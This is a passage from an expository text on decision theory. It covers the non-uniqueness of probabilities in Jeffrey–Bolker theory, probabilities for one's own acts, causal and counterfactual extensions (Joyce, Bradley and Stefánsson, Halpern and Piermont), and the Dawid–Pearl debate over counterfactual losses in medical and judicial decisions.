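If we set the desirability of T at 0, every permissible change has the form

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A)),

Des′(A) = a · Des(A) / (1 + c · Des(A)),

where a is positive and 1 + c · Des(A) is positive for every proposition in the ranking. The second description uses a = 1 and c = 1/2. Here c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of A can be any number between 0 and 1. Her preferences reveal nothing about how likely she thinks A is.

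Bolker's general result does not fix the value of T. It allows

ν′ = aν + bP and P′ = cν + dP,

provided that ad − bc > 0, that cν(T) + d = 1, and that cν(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

Des′ = (a · Des + b) / (c · Des + d).

The first condition preserves the order of the desirabilities, the second makes the new probability of T equal to 1, and the third keeps all the new probabilities positive.

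This resembles the problem with the husband's bets, where the observer could also raise a probability and lower a utility to match. That observer could choose a new probability for each state separately, but here the single number c determines all the new probabilities once the scale is fixed. Equally desirable propositions also keep their relative probabilities, because the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The preferences don't determine how likely the better propositions are compared with the worse ones. Savage would find this out by swapping the prizes so that the good result came with the other event, but Jeffrey's theory does not allow this.

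The two descriptions can give quite different accounts of a person's state of mind. Briggs imagines someone who hears a noise at the door and hopes it is the post. The post would be either a bill or a letter from a friend, and a visitor would be either a bill collector or the friend.

| | Bill | Letter | Collector | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First description: probability** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
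| **First description: desirability** | −4 | 4 | −8 | 10 |
| **Second description: probability** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| **Second description: desirability** | −5.25 | 3.5 | −14 | 7 |

On the first description, the post is worth 0.8 and a visitor −0.8, and she hopes for the post because she thinks a visitor would probably be the collector. On the second, the values are about 0.81 and −0.88. She thinks a visitor would probably be her friend, but she dreads the collector so much that she would still rather have the post. We can't tell from her preferences which description is right.

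#### Restoring uniqueness

The freedom disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Savage could not use this condition, because his theory would let someone build a gamble with infinite utility out of ever better prizes. Jeffrey's theory does not allow such a gamble to be built, because nobody can choose the probabilities of the prizes at will. But Broome notes that it is unclear what is special about the preferences of a person whose desirabilities are unlimited in both directions.

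Another remedy is to ask the agent what she believes. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, adds a ranking of propositions by how likely she thinks they are. If the person at the door says that the collector is more likely than the friend, c must be below about 0.023, which rules out the second description. If she also compares the visitors with sequences of coin tosses, her answers fix c exactly. Joyce does not regard this as a concession, because he thinks it is a mistake to try to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire.

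In 1998 Richard Bradley found a third remedy, which adds indicative conditionals, such as "if the egg is rotten, the cook has thrown it away", to the propositions the agent ranks. With some extra axioms for these conditionals, the agent's preferences alone determine her probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be a main reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey, since many of them accept only what preferences reveal. Someone who doesn't share that view may not need Bolker's theorem. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes taking probabilities and desirabilities as given and adopting the averaging formula as an axiom.

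### Probabilities for one's own acts

The cook's table gave her a 0.2 chance of using the bowl. Spohn objected to probabilities of this kind in the model of Luce and Krantz, and the philosopher Isaac Levi shares his objection. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

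The strong thesis seems to make Jeffrey's formula meaningless, because P(good given bowl) is P(good and bowl) divided by P(bowl). But the size of P(bowl) makes no difference to this ratio, just as the traveller's probability of flying made no difference to the value of flying. Rabinowicz therefore suggests that the agent could have P(good given bowl) without having P(bowl).

There are limits to how many gaps she can leave. Suppose the student, with her chances of 0.9 and 0.3, also thinks that she will have studied with probability 0.75 if she passes and 0.125 if she fails. If s is the probability that she studies and p the probability that she passes, then

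s = 0.75p + 0.125(1 − p) and p = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s).

The only solution is s = 0.5 and p = 0.6, so she has given her act a probability without meaning to. She could avoid this only by having no view about whether students who pass have studied.

#### Levi's bet

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) bases his argument on what an agent would pay for a bet on her own act. Suppose somebody offers the cook a bet that adds 10 to her utility if she uses the saucer. She already prefers to use the saucer, so she can buy the bet at any price below 10, use the saucer, and be better off. If her probability for an act is the rate at which she would bet on it, her probability of using the saucer is 1.

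Levi thinks this has an unacceptable consequence. The bowl and the bin are no longer serious possibilities for her if she is certain that she will use the saucer, so they are not options. Only the best act is left, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. He claims that probabilities for one's own acts are useless in deliberation and cannot be the same thing as betting rates, but he does not claim that having them is incoherent.

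Rabinowicz replies that her willingness to take the bet and use the saucer does not show what she would pay for the bet by itself. If she doubted that she would use the saucer, she might turn the bet down. Levi answers that she cannot have this doubt if taking the bet and using the saucer is one of her options. The bet by itself would arise in a different situation, in which she was predicting what she would do and no longer choosing.

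Levi's reply seems right about his own example, but it shows only that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. The archer who will be paid for missing has beliefs about his aim, even though his bets don't reveal them. Rabinowicz also asks what happens to an earlier prediction. If the cook thought yesterday, on good evidence, that she would probably use the saucer, it is odd for her to lose this opinion when she starts to choose, since she still remembers the evidence. He considers whether she keeps the opinion as an observer of herself but sets it aside as a chooser.

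Some predictions do interfere with a choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who sees a machine's prediction of his act and always does the opposite. If Bob is also the machine, he cannot correctly predict his own act with certainty. But if he thinks the two acts are equally likely, he has no prediction to defy, so the case supports the weak thesis more than the strong one.

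According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a person's view of her future is a prediction if it rests on evidence about what is likely, and a decision if it rests on reasons for acting. In one example, neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will go, but she has not decided to.

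Joyce disagrees with Levi too, although he accepts that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying the choice. Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi's disagreement is largely about words, because Joyce uses "belief", "prediction" and "intention" differently from Levi. They add that Joyce is committed to the most plausible version of Levi's thesis.

If all sides agree that these probabilities do not affect which act is best, the remaining disagreement is about Bolker's theorem. The theorem requires the cook to rank "I use the bowl or the saucer" and "the egg is rotten", but she cannot value either without some idea of what she will do. Rabinowicz accepts that anyone who holds the strong thesis would have to weaken Jeffrey's conditions on preference considerably.

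### Probability zero and impossibility

The averaging axiom rules out propositions with probability zero. If A is better than B and B has probability zero, then "A or B" is worth exactly as much as A, but the axiom requires it to be worth less. Bolker therefore left such propositions out of the algebra.

Something with probability zero may still be possible. Levi gives the example of a fair coin tossed endlessly. The proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it could fail to do so, and an agent need not rule that out. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes the same point about the constants of physics, since any exact value may have probability zero.

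Another commenter suggests that atomless algebras avoid the problem. Strictly, the requirement of positive probability, rather than atomlessness, removes these cases by treating a proposition with probability zero as if it were the contradiction. The agent can still consider whether a constant lies in some small range, but not whether it has one exact value.

The exclusion causes more trouble with acts. Suppose the cook has decided to use the saucer, so that the probability of her using it is 1. Using the saucer then has the same desirability as T, and the bowl and the bin have no defined desirability. Jeffrey distinguished her desirabilities before and after the decision. Joyce objects that this is not enough, because the cook should still be able to judge that the bowl would have been better news than the bin, rather than only remember that she once thought so.

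Joyce recommends *Rényi–Popper measures*, which take conditional probabilities as basic, so these can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. If the agent keeps a 0.9 probability that the egg is good given that she uses the bowl, then the bowl is worth 90 and the bin 71, even though she is sure she will use neither. These measures therefore distinguish an act she could perform but will not from an omelette that could not exist, whereas Bolker's algebra treats the two alike.

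### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a model for an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. Its *richness* requirement is that the model contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about her own acts and beliefs. Its *austerity* requirement is that the model contain only events she thinks are possible.

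According to the post, Savage's theory fails both requirements because his agent has no probabilities for her own acts and has to rank impossible ones. Jeffrey's agent can have a probability for "I will pick up the pen", just as she can for "it will rain", and she ranks only what she thinks could happen. The post does not claim that this solves every problem about agents of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes as a possible weakness that Jeffrey's agent seems to assess her own options from the outside, as another person might.

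One commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if we interpret his terms broadly. An "act" could be anything the agent ranks, and a "state" could be whatever determines the consequence once the act is given, including facts about the agent. Levi (1992) had made a similar point in *Feasibility*. He thought Savage could have spoken of act, state and consequence propositions without changing the substance of his view, and that nothing in Savage's system prevents us from assigning utilities to states or probabilities to consequences.

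This may answer the complaint about richness, but it makes austerity harder to achieve. If "the cook uses the bowl" is part of a state, Savage's theory still requires the act of using the saucer to have an outcome in that state. Each such state rules out all her acts but one, so most entries in the table describe things that could not happen.

The same commenter thought that Jeffrey and Bolker ask more of the agent, since she has to rank a highly structured set of propositions and not just a list of acts. An observer can watch the cook choose a saucer, but not choose between "the egg is rotten" and "the egg is good", because neither is up to her.

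#### Counterfactuals under austerity

Another commenter found that austerity had a "weird relationship with counterfactuals", since a counterfactual often concerns something the agent is certain did not happen. The post accepts that a strong form of austerity would rule out some counterfactuals, and one of its authors regards this as an advantage. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty. Afterwards she sees what was in both, and then faces a similar pair of rooms. When she says "I should have entered room B", the useful part of her thought is a lesson about the next choice.

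They admit that this does not work for every counterfactual. For example, Bob, a patient who loses a fair coin toss for a kidney, cares whether he would have received it had the coin landed the other way, even if there will never be another toss.

A third objection concerned what an agent can "meaningfully consider". Suppose she wakes on seven days with no memory of the earlier ones, and each day chooses between two envelopes. The location of the money depends on her forgotten choices, so if she keeps choosing one envelope, the money is in the other on six of the seven days. Whatever probability she gives to "the money is in envelope 1 today", acting on it seems to prove her wrong. The paper replies that, once "today" has a precise meaning, richness only requires the model to include the probabilities she has. It does not determine which probabilities she should have.

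### Adding a causal rule

Jeffrey recommended choosing the act with the highest desirability, which is the rule of evidential decision theory. Broome uses a prisoner's dilemma between twins, taken from David Lewis, to show the difficulty with this rule. You and your twin each act nicely or nastily, and you care only about your own payoff.

| | Your twin acts nicely | Your twin acts nastily |
|---|---|---|
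| **You act nicely** | 5 | 0 |
| **You act nastily** | 7 | 1 |

Suppose you and the other player think so much alike that there is a 0.9 chance you will do the same thing. Acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. But your act has no influence on hers, and you do better by acting nastily whatever she does.

Broome responds by distinguishing valuation from decision. You ought to act nastily, but it would be better for you if you acted nicely, in the sense that you would be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely. Jeffrey's theory measures this kind of value correctly, and Savage's cannot express it. Broome thinks the objection succeeds only if we treat desirability as a guide to choice.

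Joyce keeps Bolker's propositions and changes how the agent supposes that she acts. Write P(S ‖ A) for the probability of S on the supposition that A. The value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) · u(S & A).

If the agent supposes A as news, P(S ‖ A) is the ordinary conditional probability and the formula is Jeffrey's. If she supposes that she brings A about, P(S ‖ A) is the probability that S would have if she did A. In the twin case, this second probability is the same for both acts. If the probability that her twin acts nicely is 0.5, acting nicely is worth 2.5 and acting nastily is worth 4. The two theories give each cell the same value but differ on which beliefs the agent should use to assess her acts.

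Joyce proves a representation theorem that covers both kinds of supposition. The agent ranks propositions by probability and by preference under each supposition, and the supposed probabilities have to meet three conditions:

- for each A, they obey the ordinary laws of probability;
- P(A ‖ A) = 1;
- P(X ‖ A) is at least as high as P(X and A).

With further axioms linking the two rankings, the agent's probabilities are unique and her utilities are fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not establish what would happen if she acted, so a causal theorist has to add conditions that make her probabilities under a supposition reflect the agent's causal beliefs. When those beliefs take the form of dependency hypotheses, the rule is Lewis's formula, which *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) also uses.

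Joyce rejects the foundations of two earlier theorems because they require acts that a reasonable agent might think impossible. Allan Gibbard had adapted Savage's theorem, which requires constant acts. He added that the agent must be certain that the states do not depend on her acts, and certain of every result she cares about once the act and state are given. Brad Armendt had adapted a theory of Fishburn's, which requires *mitigators* that can offset any good or bad event, even an asteroid about to destroy all life on earth.

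The causal rule makes Jeffrey's theory less austere. When an agent who trusts an infallible predictor supposes that she takes both boxes, a causal theorist holds the boxes' contents fixed, so finding the million may have a positive probability and therefore need a utility. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* concedes in its discussion that some causal versions would violate a strong form of austerity, but says that these versions still demand less than Savage's theory.

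Even the causal rule does not require the cook to assign a value to a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. When she supposes that she breaks the egg into the bowl, she holds fixed whether it is rotten and what a rotten egg does to an omelette, so this outcome also has probability zero under that supposition.

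## Stating the causal structure inside the model

Jeffrey's theory leaves out the causal beliefs that lead the cook to rule out a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Another way to deal with impossible combinations is to include these beliefs in the model. "A rotten egg would spoil the bowl" then becomes something she can believe, doubt or care about.

### Counterfactual propositions

Jeffrey tried to add counterfactuals to his theory and gave up. Bradley and Stefánsson think he was too pessimistic. They replace his possible worlds with pairs of worlds. The first is the actual world, and the second, which they call the *counteractual* world, is the one that would be actual if some supposition were true. If the agent considers several suppositions, the pair becomes a longer list, with a counteractual world for each.

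Suppose the cook throws the egg away unopened and eats a five-egg omelette. With the utilities from the first section, how good this is depends on what would have happened if she had used the bowl.

| What happens | What would have happened with the bowl | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Five-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | 70 |
| Five-egg omelette | ruined bowl | 80 |

Savage had to write "and one good egg destroyed" into one of these outcomes. Here the outcome is the same in both rows, and the waste is the difference between what happened and what would have happened.

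Diamond's case works in the same way. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. This is worth 100 if Ann would have got it on tails, and 90 if Bob would have got it on tails too. Broome would describe the better outcome as fair, but Bradley and Stefánsson object that this does not explain what makes it fair. In their theory, the toss is the proposition that Bob gets the kidney on heads and Ann gets it on tails. "Ann gets it however the coin lands" is a different proposition, and a consistent one, so nobody has to value Savage's impossible constant act.

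These propositions form a Boolean algebra, so Bolker's theorem applies to them directly. An agent can therefore obey averaging and impartiality while caring about regret or fairness.

#### Which worlds could have been actual?

A *selection function* determines which counteractual worlds go with each actual world. Bradley and Stefánsson place three conditions on it:

- The supposition is true in every world selected.
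- At least one world is selected, unless the supposition is a contradiction.
- If the supposition is actually true, the actual world is among those selected.

Many theories of counterfactuals strengthen the last condition to *centring*, under which only the actual world is then selected. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that this suits causal claims. If the cook uses the bowl and the telephone happens to ring, centring makes it true that the telephone would ring if she used the bowl, even though the two are unrelated. Their general theory does not assume centring, but the simple version they work with implies it. That version also implies, as Gibbard and Harper's formula did, that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

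None of the three conditions is about causes. A selection function could satisfy them all and still pair a world where the egg is rotten and in the bin with one where the cook uses the bowl and the egg is good. Her causal beliefs have to rule out this pairing. If she holds fixed whether the egg is rotten, the algebra contains no proposition that the egg is rotten but would have made a six-egg omelette, so she doesn't need to assign it a value.

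#### Expected utility as a special case

Bradley and Stefánsson also give two conditions that, if centring holds, are enough for such an agent to maximise expected utility in the usual sense. The first is that she does not care what would have happened under a false supposition. The second is that what actually happens is probabilistically independent of what would have happened.

They find the independence condition implausible. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If you open one and find it empty, you can be sure you would have won by opening the other. They conclude that rationality does not require us to maximise expected utility.

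The box example is weak evidence against Savage, however. Bradley and Stefánsson's definition applies the expected utility formula to every way of dividing up the possibilities, including by which box you open. Savage would use the location of the prize as his states, because your choice does not influence it. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this restriction does not help with people who care about what would have happened. The kidney case supports them, because no choice of states will make the toss better than both its results unless the description of the results changes too.

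### Variables, equations and interventions

A selection function leaves the agent's causal beliefs implicit, whereas a *structural causal model* states them as equations. Such models go back to work by economists in the 1940s and 1950s, and Pearl has championed them more recently.

Factors outside the model determine the *exogenous* variables, and the model's equations determine the *endogenous* ones. In a model of the omelette example, the condition of the egg is exogenous, while the cook's act and her breakfast are endogenous. The equation for breakfast is Savage's table, which gives a result for each combination of act and egg condition.

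An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the equation for the cook's act represents her habit of throwing doubtful eggs away. Intervening to make her use the bowl removes that equation, but the equation for breakfast still applies, so a rotten egg still ruins the bowl's contents.

Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, give the example of a central bank that sets an interest rate. Each variable is 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. Growth is exogenous. The other equations are

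inflation = 1 − rate,

employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth),

and the rate stays where it was unless the bank intervenes. The bank's utility is 2 × employment − inflation.

| | High growth | Low growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Set a high rate** | high employment, low inflation: 2 | low employment, low inflation: 0 |
| **Set a low rate** | high employment, high inflation: 1 | high employment, high inflation: 1 |

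If the probability of high growth is p, a high rate is worth 2p and a low rate is worth 1, so the bank should set a high rate if p is above one half. If it could observe growth first, it could set a high rate when growth was high and a low rate otherwise. This plan is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is better than either fixed rate unless the bank is already certain about growth.

#### Recovering causal beliefs from preferences

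Here the equations explain the bank's preferences. Halpern and Piermont show when an observer can instead work out an agent's equations from her preferences. The agent has to rank every intervention on the endogenous variables and every conditional plan of the form "if this is so, do A, otherwise do B".

An observer can test for a causal belief by looking at the agent's preferences. If the agent thinks that doing A would give some variable the value z, she should be indifferent between doing A and doing A while also setting that variable to z. For example, when growth is low, the bank is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate while also forcing employment down. It would rather set a high rate while forcing employment up, which is worth 2 rather than 0. The observer can infer that the bank expects a high rate to reduce employment when growth is low.

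The theorem has five axioms:

- *Cancellation.* Take two lists of n actions which, whatever values the variables have, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If the agent likes each of the first n − 1 actions on one list at least as much as its counterpart on the other, she cannot also prefer the last action on that list to its counterpart.
- *Model uniqueness.* For any values of the exogenous variables, at most one set of values for the endogenous variables matters to her choices.
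- *Definiteness.* After any intervention, each remaining variable has at least one value that she would be indifferent to having imposed on it as well.
- *Centredness.* Setting some variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- *Recursivity.* No variable affects itself through a circle of other variables.

Cancellation gives the observer a set of states and utilities that add up across them. The other axioms ensure that the result is a causal model. An agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximising expected utility under some set of equations, some probability function over the exogenous variables and some utility function.

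If definiteness holds in a stronger form, with exactly one such value for each variable, then the equations are also unique in every situation that matters to the agent's choices. The stronger form is demanding because it requires the agent to care about every variable. If the cook did not mind washing up, the observer could not tell whether she thought using a saucer would leave it dirty. Even the bank fails the stronger condition, because once inflation and employment are fixed, it does not care about the rate.

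The theorem does not make the probabilities unique. The utility function covers complete descriptions, including the exogenous variables, so an observer can rescale it as he could with the husband's bets. If the bank gives high growth a probability of 0.6, it has the same preferences as a bank that gives it 0.2 but cares three times as much about results when growth is high and half as much when growth is low. The observer can learn that the bank thinks interest rates affect employment only when growth is low, but not how likely it thinks low growth is. Savage's method does the opposite, deriving probabilities from a table that already contains the causal beliefs.

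#### The impossible omelette again

Halpern and Piermont's method also brings back the acts that other theorists worked to remove. To test whether the cook thinks a rotten egg spoils an omelette, the observer must ask how she ranks "use the bowl" against "use the bowl, and set the breakfast to a six-egg omelette". If the egg is rotten, nobody can provide the second option. The utility function must also assign a value to a rotten egg in the bowl together with a six-egg omelette.

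The description is at least no longer contradictory. It specifies that the equation for breakfast fails and that the egg stays rotten. But it does not explain how the omelette comes about, which was also the problem with Savage's version.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of the equations. Halpern and Piermont suggest representing doubt with an extra exogenous variable, a switch. If the bank is unsure whether the rate affects inflation, the equation becomes inflation = 1 − rate × switch, and the bank assigns probabilities to the switch's two positions. Savage did much the same when he doubled the cook's states. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) instead gives the agent probabilities for whole causal models and proves a version of Savage's theorem for such an agent.

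### When is an intervention well defined?

A structural model lets us write "set her weight to 20 kg less" as easily as "set the rate to high", even though a person can lose 20 kg through diet, surgery or illness, which have different effects on her health. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, whom *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes, raised this problem about body mass index (BMI). Because nobody in an observational study knows how each person came to have a BMI of 20, they thought the outcome a person would have had if assigned that BMI was "too vague a concept" to use in a causal comparison.

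The same vagueness affects utilities. Suppose a woman learns that she will weigh 20 kg less next year, but not why.

| How she loses the weight | Value to her | Probability, given that she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diet and exercise** | 60 | 0.3 |
| **Surgery** | 30 | 0.1 |
| **Serious illness** | −80 | 0.6 |

In Jeffrey's theory, "I shall weigh 20 kg less" has a desirability of 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.6 × (−80) = −27. This sensibly measures how bad the news would be, but it doesn't show whether she should try to lose weight. If she diets successfully, the result is worth 60, but the intervention has no single utility until someone specifies the means.

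"Use the bowl or the saucer" has a similar problem, since its value in Jeffrey's theory depends on how likely the cook is to use each. In a structural model, we can set a variable to one value, but we cannot set it to "one or the other" without specifying how to choose between them.

The description can leave out the means if they make no difference to anything the agent cares about. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* discusses Yanovski and colleagues' way of checking this. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to lose weight, only to receive treatments that may cause weight loss. Some of these, such as exercise or a better diet, may also improve health in other ways. But researchers can assign people to several treatments that work through different mechanisms. If all of these improve health to a similar degree, it is more plausible that the weight loss itself is responsible.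 Otherwise, the model needs a separate intervention for each treatment.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if every causal claim needs a well-specified intervention, high blood pressure and the BRCA1 gene can no longer count as causes, and nobody could say how many deaths a year are due to obesity. This is a serious objection to a general theory of causes, but it matters less for a theory of choice. Someone who decides to lose weight has to use some method. If she carries a harmful gene, she can treat this as a state, which nobody needs to be able to change.

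By the same test, "set the breakfast to a six-egg omelette" is not well defined when the egg is rotten, because its value depends on whether a neighbour brings another egg or the rotten one goes in unnoticed.

### Events that join two potential outcomes

Even if two treatments are well defined, it may be unclear how their results combine in a single patient. A *potential outcome* is the result a patient would have under a given treatment, whether or not she receives it. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 60 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients recover, and the rest die.

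The trial does not show what share of patients, h, "would recover untreated and die if treated". Half of all patients would recover untreated, so the share who would recover either way is 0.5 − h. Since 0.6 would recover if treated, the treatment would save 0.6 − (0.5 − h) = 0.1 + h. The remaining 0.4 − h would die either way. No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

| | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
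|---|---|---|---|
| **Recover either way** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Recover only if treated** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Recover only if untreated** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Die either way** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Gain in recoveries from treating everyone** | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Gain after a penalty of 0.5 per person harmed** | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because no patient is both treated and untreated. A doctor who counts only recoveries does not need to know h and should treat everyone. But a doctor may think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. If she subtracts 0.5 for each person harmed, the gain from treating is 0.1 − 0.5h, and she cannot tell from the trial whether to treat.

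Bradley and Stefánsson's theory lets her value such an event, as it lets Diamond value the claim that Bob got the kidney but Ann would have got it on tails. The hospital knows who would get the kidney on each result of the toss, because it made the rule that links the coin to the patients. The cook can find out what would have happened by opening the egg she threw away. The doctor has no such rule and no way to check what would have happened.

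#### Dawid's case against them

The statistician Philip Dawid argues that decisions should not depend on events of this kind. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. Researchers also cannot test their assumptions about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In the table, for example, two assumptions fit the trial perfectly but give different values of h. The value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if a researcher assumes that a patient's two outcomes are independent, and 0 if she assumes that the treatment never harms anyone.

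Dawid's alternative compares the distribution of results under each treatment and chooses the better one. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, explains that this approach uses graphs, interventions and a variable for who or what sets the treatment, but no potential outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call recent proposals by Pearl and others to base medical decisions on events defined by potential outcomes "dangerously misguided".

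Part of the danger is that more patients may die. If h is 0.4, the doctor with the penalty withholds a treatment that would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that when the outcome is death, a policy that is best by a counterfactual standard will usually lead to more deaths than one based on the results of each treatment alone. A defender of the penalty can accept this, because she never claimed that only the number of deaths matters, but she would then be letting patients die to avoid harms whose number she does not know.

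#### Pearl's case for them

Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, replies that counterfactuals have empirical content and scientific laws depend on them. To state a law is to claim that certain relations continue to hold when circumstances change. Ohm's law, for instance, lets us calculate the current that would have flowed through a wire at a different voltage. If we know the equations and the values of the exogenous variables, we can work out both potential outcomes, as we can for the bank's two interest rates.

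Doctors rarely know the equations, but other data can help. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, mention that several researchers, including Pearl, have used observational data to narrow such ranges. Suppose that, outside the trial, similar patients choose for themselves whether to take the treatment. Half take it, and all of them recover. Of the half who refuse it, one in five recovers.

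The treatment harmed none of the patients who chose it, since they all recovered. It could have harmed only those who refused it and recovered without it, and they make up 10 per cent of all patients. So h is at most 0.1, and the doctor's gain from treating everyone is at least 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She can now recommend the treatment, provided it works equally well whether patients choose it or a trial assigns it to them.

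This shows that evidence can bear on such events, but a follower of Dawid could use the same evidence without referring to those events. The two sets of data imply that all the patients who want the treatment would recover with it, and 80 per cent of them would recover without it. Of those who do not want it, 20 per cent would recover either way. A doctor can therefore ask her patients whether they want the treatment and treat those who say yes, without estimating how many people it would harm.

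Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with his own causal graphs. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replies that Pearl has misunderstood the framework because he is attached to graphs without the extra variable for how the treatment is set. Both use interventions to decide what to do, but they disagree about whether an agent should also use claims about the results two treatments would have in the same person.

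### Are such preferences consistent?

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raise a different worry, that these preferences are irrational. Suppose an agent must choose between two revolvers, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If she survives and the other gun would have killed her, she gives herself 1 point for having chosen the more dangerous gun, but only half a point for having chosen the safer one. If the two results are independent, her expected score is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 with the more dangerous gun and 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 with the safer one, so she picks the gun that is more likely to kill her.

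Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the problem is the choice of points. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release people before trial or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 1/7 of cases and cause one in 5/42. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably release them.

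They also prove that such preferences can be consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to stay the same when both options are mixed with a third. Preferences based on counterfactual utilities satisfy these axioms if the agent ranks full descriptions that state the decision and every potential outcome. Violations can appear if an observer looks only at the results that actually occur.

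These descriptions contain no contradictory pairs, because each one lists what every option would produce and which option the agent takes, and together these determine the actual result. But the proof still relies on preferences about policies that nobody could carry out. The doctor has to rank *oracle policies*, such as treating exactly those patients who would die without the treatment and recover with it. These resemble the cook's plans for a good egg and a rotten one, but the cook can open the egg to check, whereas the doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

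### Which losses can be estimated?

Koch and Imai look for a compromise between counting only actual results and relying on unobservable events. They measure decisions by a *loss*, a utility with its sign reversed. They ask which losses allow a researcher to estimate the difference between two policies when she sees only one outcome per patient. She may assume that patients who received different treatments are comparable once she accounts for their recorded characteristics, and that every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

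Their answer is that the loss has to be *additive*. With two options, and leaving out patients' characteristics, it must have the form

L(d, y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + c(y₀, y₁),

where d is the decision, y₀ is the outcome without treatment and y₁ is the outcome with it. Each w depends on only one potential outcome, so the researcher can estimate its average from the patients who received that option. She cannot estimate the average of c, but it is the same whatever she decides and drops out of the comparison. Koch and Imai prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If a loss is not additive, two populations can produce the same data and yet differ in how much better one policy is than another.

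The penalty for harm fails this condition. It applies only if the doctor treats a patient who dies with treatment but would have recovered without it, so it depends on the decision and both outcomes at once. If the doctor knows that the treatment never harms anyone, h is zero and the problem disappears. Koch and Imai show more generally that, when there are only two possible outcomes, a causal assumption of this kind makes every loss additive.

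The doctor could instead impose a penalty of 0.1 for treating anyone who would have recovered anyway. This penalty is additive because it depends only on the decision and y₀. Half the patients would have recovered untreated, so the gain from treating everyone is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With only two options, however, any decision reached with an additive loss could also be reached with an ordinary loss. The doctor would make the same decision if she ignored what would have happened otherwise and valued a recovery without treatment at 1.1 instead of 1. The gain from treating everyone would then be 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, as before.

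Additive losses can do more when there are three options. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release a defendant, supervise him or detain him until trial. Suppose a new crime has a loss of 100 and detention, which always prevents crime, has a loss of 25. Detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision adds 20 to the loss. If 60 per cent of defendants would commit no crime when released, release has an expected loss of 40.

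| Share who would commit no crime under supervision | Loss from release | Loss from detention |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 40 | 25 + 20 × 0.6 = 37 |
| **0.9** | 40 | 25 + 20 × 0.9 = 43 |

Detention is better than release in the first row and worse in the second, although release and detention each have the same result in both rows. No loss that depends only on the decision and its actual result can produce this reversal. The judge can estimate everything he needs from separate groups of released and supervised defendants, without knowing how any one person would have behaved under both release and supervision.
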